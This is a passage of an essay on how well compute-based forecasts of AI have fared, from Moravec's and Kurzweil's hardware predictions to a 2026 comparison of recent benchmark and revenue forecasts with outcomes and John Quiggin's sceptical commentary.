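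This also makes a plausible date less impressive. In 2017, 10¹³ operations per second cost about $1,000. According to the table, the same money would buy 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range, between about 2030 and 2044. Almost any serious estimate of the brain's computing power therefore gives a date in the first half of this century, so a forecaster could name a plausible decade even if their estimate was wrong by a factor of thousands.

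Two other mistakes cause much larger errors in a forecast. One is choosing the wrong thing to measure, since estimates of the training a machine needs vary far more than estimates of the brain's speed. The other is getting the growth rate wrong. A millionfold increase takes 20 years if computing power doubles every year and 40 if it doubles every two years. A wrong growth rate was the main problem with Cotra's forecast and with Moravec's 1976 price forecast.

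### Hits, misses and rival forecasts

The hardware forecasts give a fairer test than the dates for intelligence, because most of them have already come due.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: brain power for $1 million | 1986 | Reached by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: brain power for $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: the same for $1,000 | 2030 | Reached in 2017 |
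| Waltz, 1988: brain power for $20 million | 2012 | Not reached by 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 1992: personal neural computer | 2012 | Not reached by 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998: home computer | Before 2030 | Reached in 2018, at low precision |
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer at his lower bound | 2004 to 2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: brain power for $4,000 | 2019 | At least 31 times too slow |
| Legg, 2009: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2020 | Reached in 2022 |

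Four of the nine forecasts came true on time, and Legg's came true two years late. Three of the four successes are Moravec's, and he used one of the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power, which made his targets easier to reach. People still discuss these nine forecasts, so the full record, including forgotten forecasts, may be worse.

Forecasts of machine intelligence based on computing power have so far either missed or not yet reached their dates. The date Moravec gave, 1986, has passed. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, although his outer limit is 2030. Yudkowsky, who had followed the same reasoning as a teenager, in 1999 considered 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people. The remaining forecasts have later dates, so the fact that they haven't failed is not yet evidence of skill.

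Kurzweil also wrongly expected economic growth to accelerate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found that between 2002 and 2024, growth in the United States exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Forecasters who paid little attention to computing power did better at first. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the 1970s suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, and Moravec, who expected it within ten years, was wrong. Later, the forecasters who focused on computing power did better. The median forecast in the book on emerging technologies was 2085, while Kurzweil predicted 2029 and Legg 2025 to 2028. Human-level AI has not arrived, but 2085 now looks much too late. Nobody recorded how each contributor to the book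 reasoned, so their error may have had causes other than neglecting hardware.

Moravec's record counts against one possible explanation, that people who think about computing power simply prefer early dates. That preference was a mistake in 1976 and an advantage after 2000, but the same way of thinking led Moravec to move his date back by decades once he considered what ordinary researchers could afford. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* gives a more general reason to prefer a calculation to an opinion. In it, Armstrong summarises a study he wrote with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They examined five well-known cases and concluded that models do better than expert judgement and that experts are usually overconfident.

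### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks their forecasts would have done well if readers had taken "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

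| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task done with 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

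The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to such a problem less than two years later. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

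Todd, who had himself given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly blames a failure to think in ratios. On a steady exponential curve, a test score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20. Moravec and Kurzweil drew their graphs on logarithmic scales, which made them less likely to miss this. But Todd's results cover only 18 months and mostly concern tests and revenue, so they cannot show that anyone's date for human-level AI was right.

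The Australian economist John Quiggin remains sceptical. The same month, Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He also reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil, in which he had observed that computing was advancing fast while transport and much else had barely changed. Quiggin (2026) returned to the point in November in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, finding very little growth in productivity four years after the launch of ChatGPT.

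Two weeks later, Quiggin (2026) was more cautious. *The singularity and the knife-edge* describes one future in which superintelligent agents take over the economy and another in which AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves others largely unaffected. Quiggin found the second a little more plausible but wrote that "no one can tell for sure". Todd agrees with him that the economy has changed little so far, but they disagree about what to expect next. Rapid progress on mathematics and programming tests cannot settle this disagreement, because Quiggin already expects AI to transform those fields.
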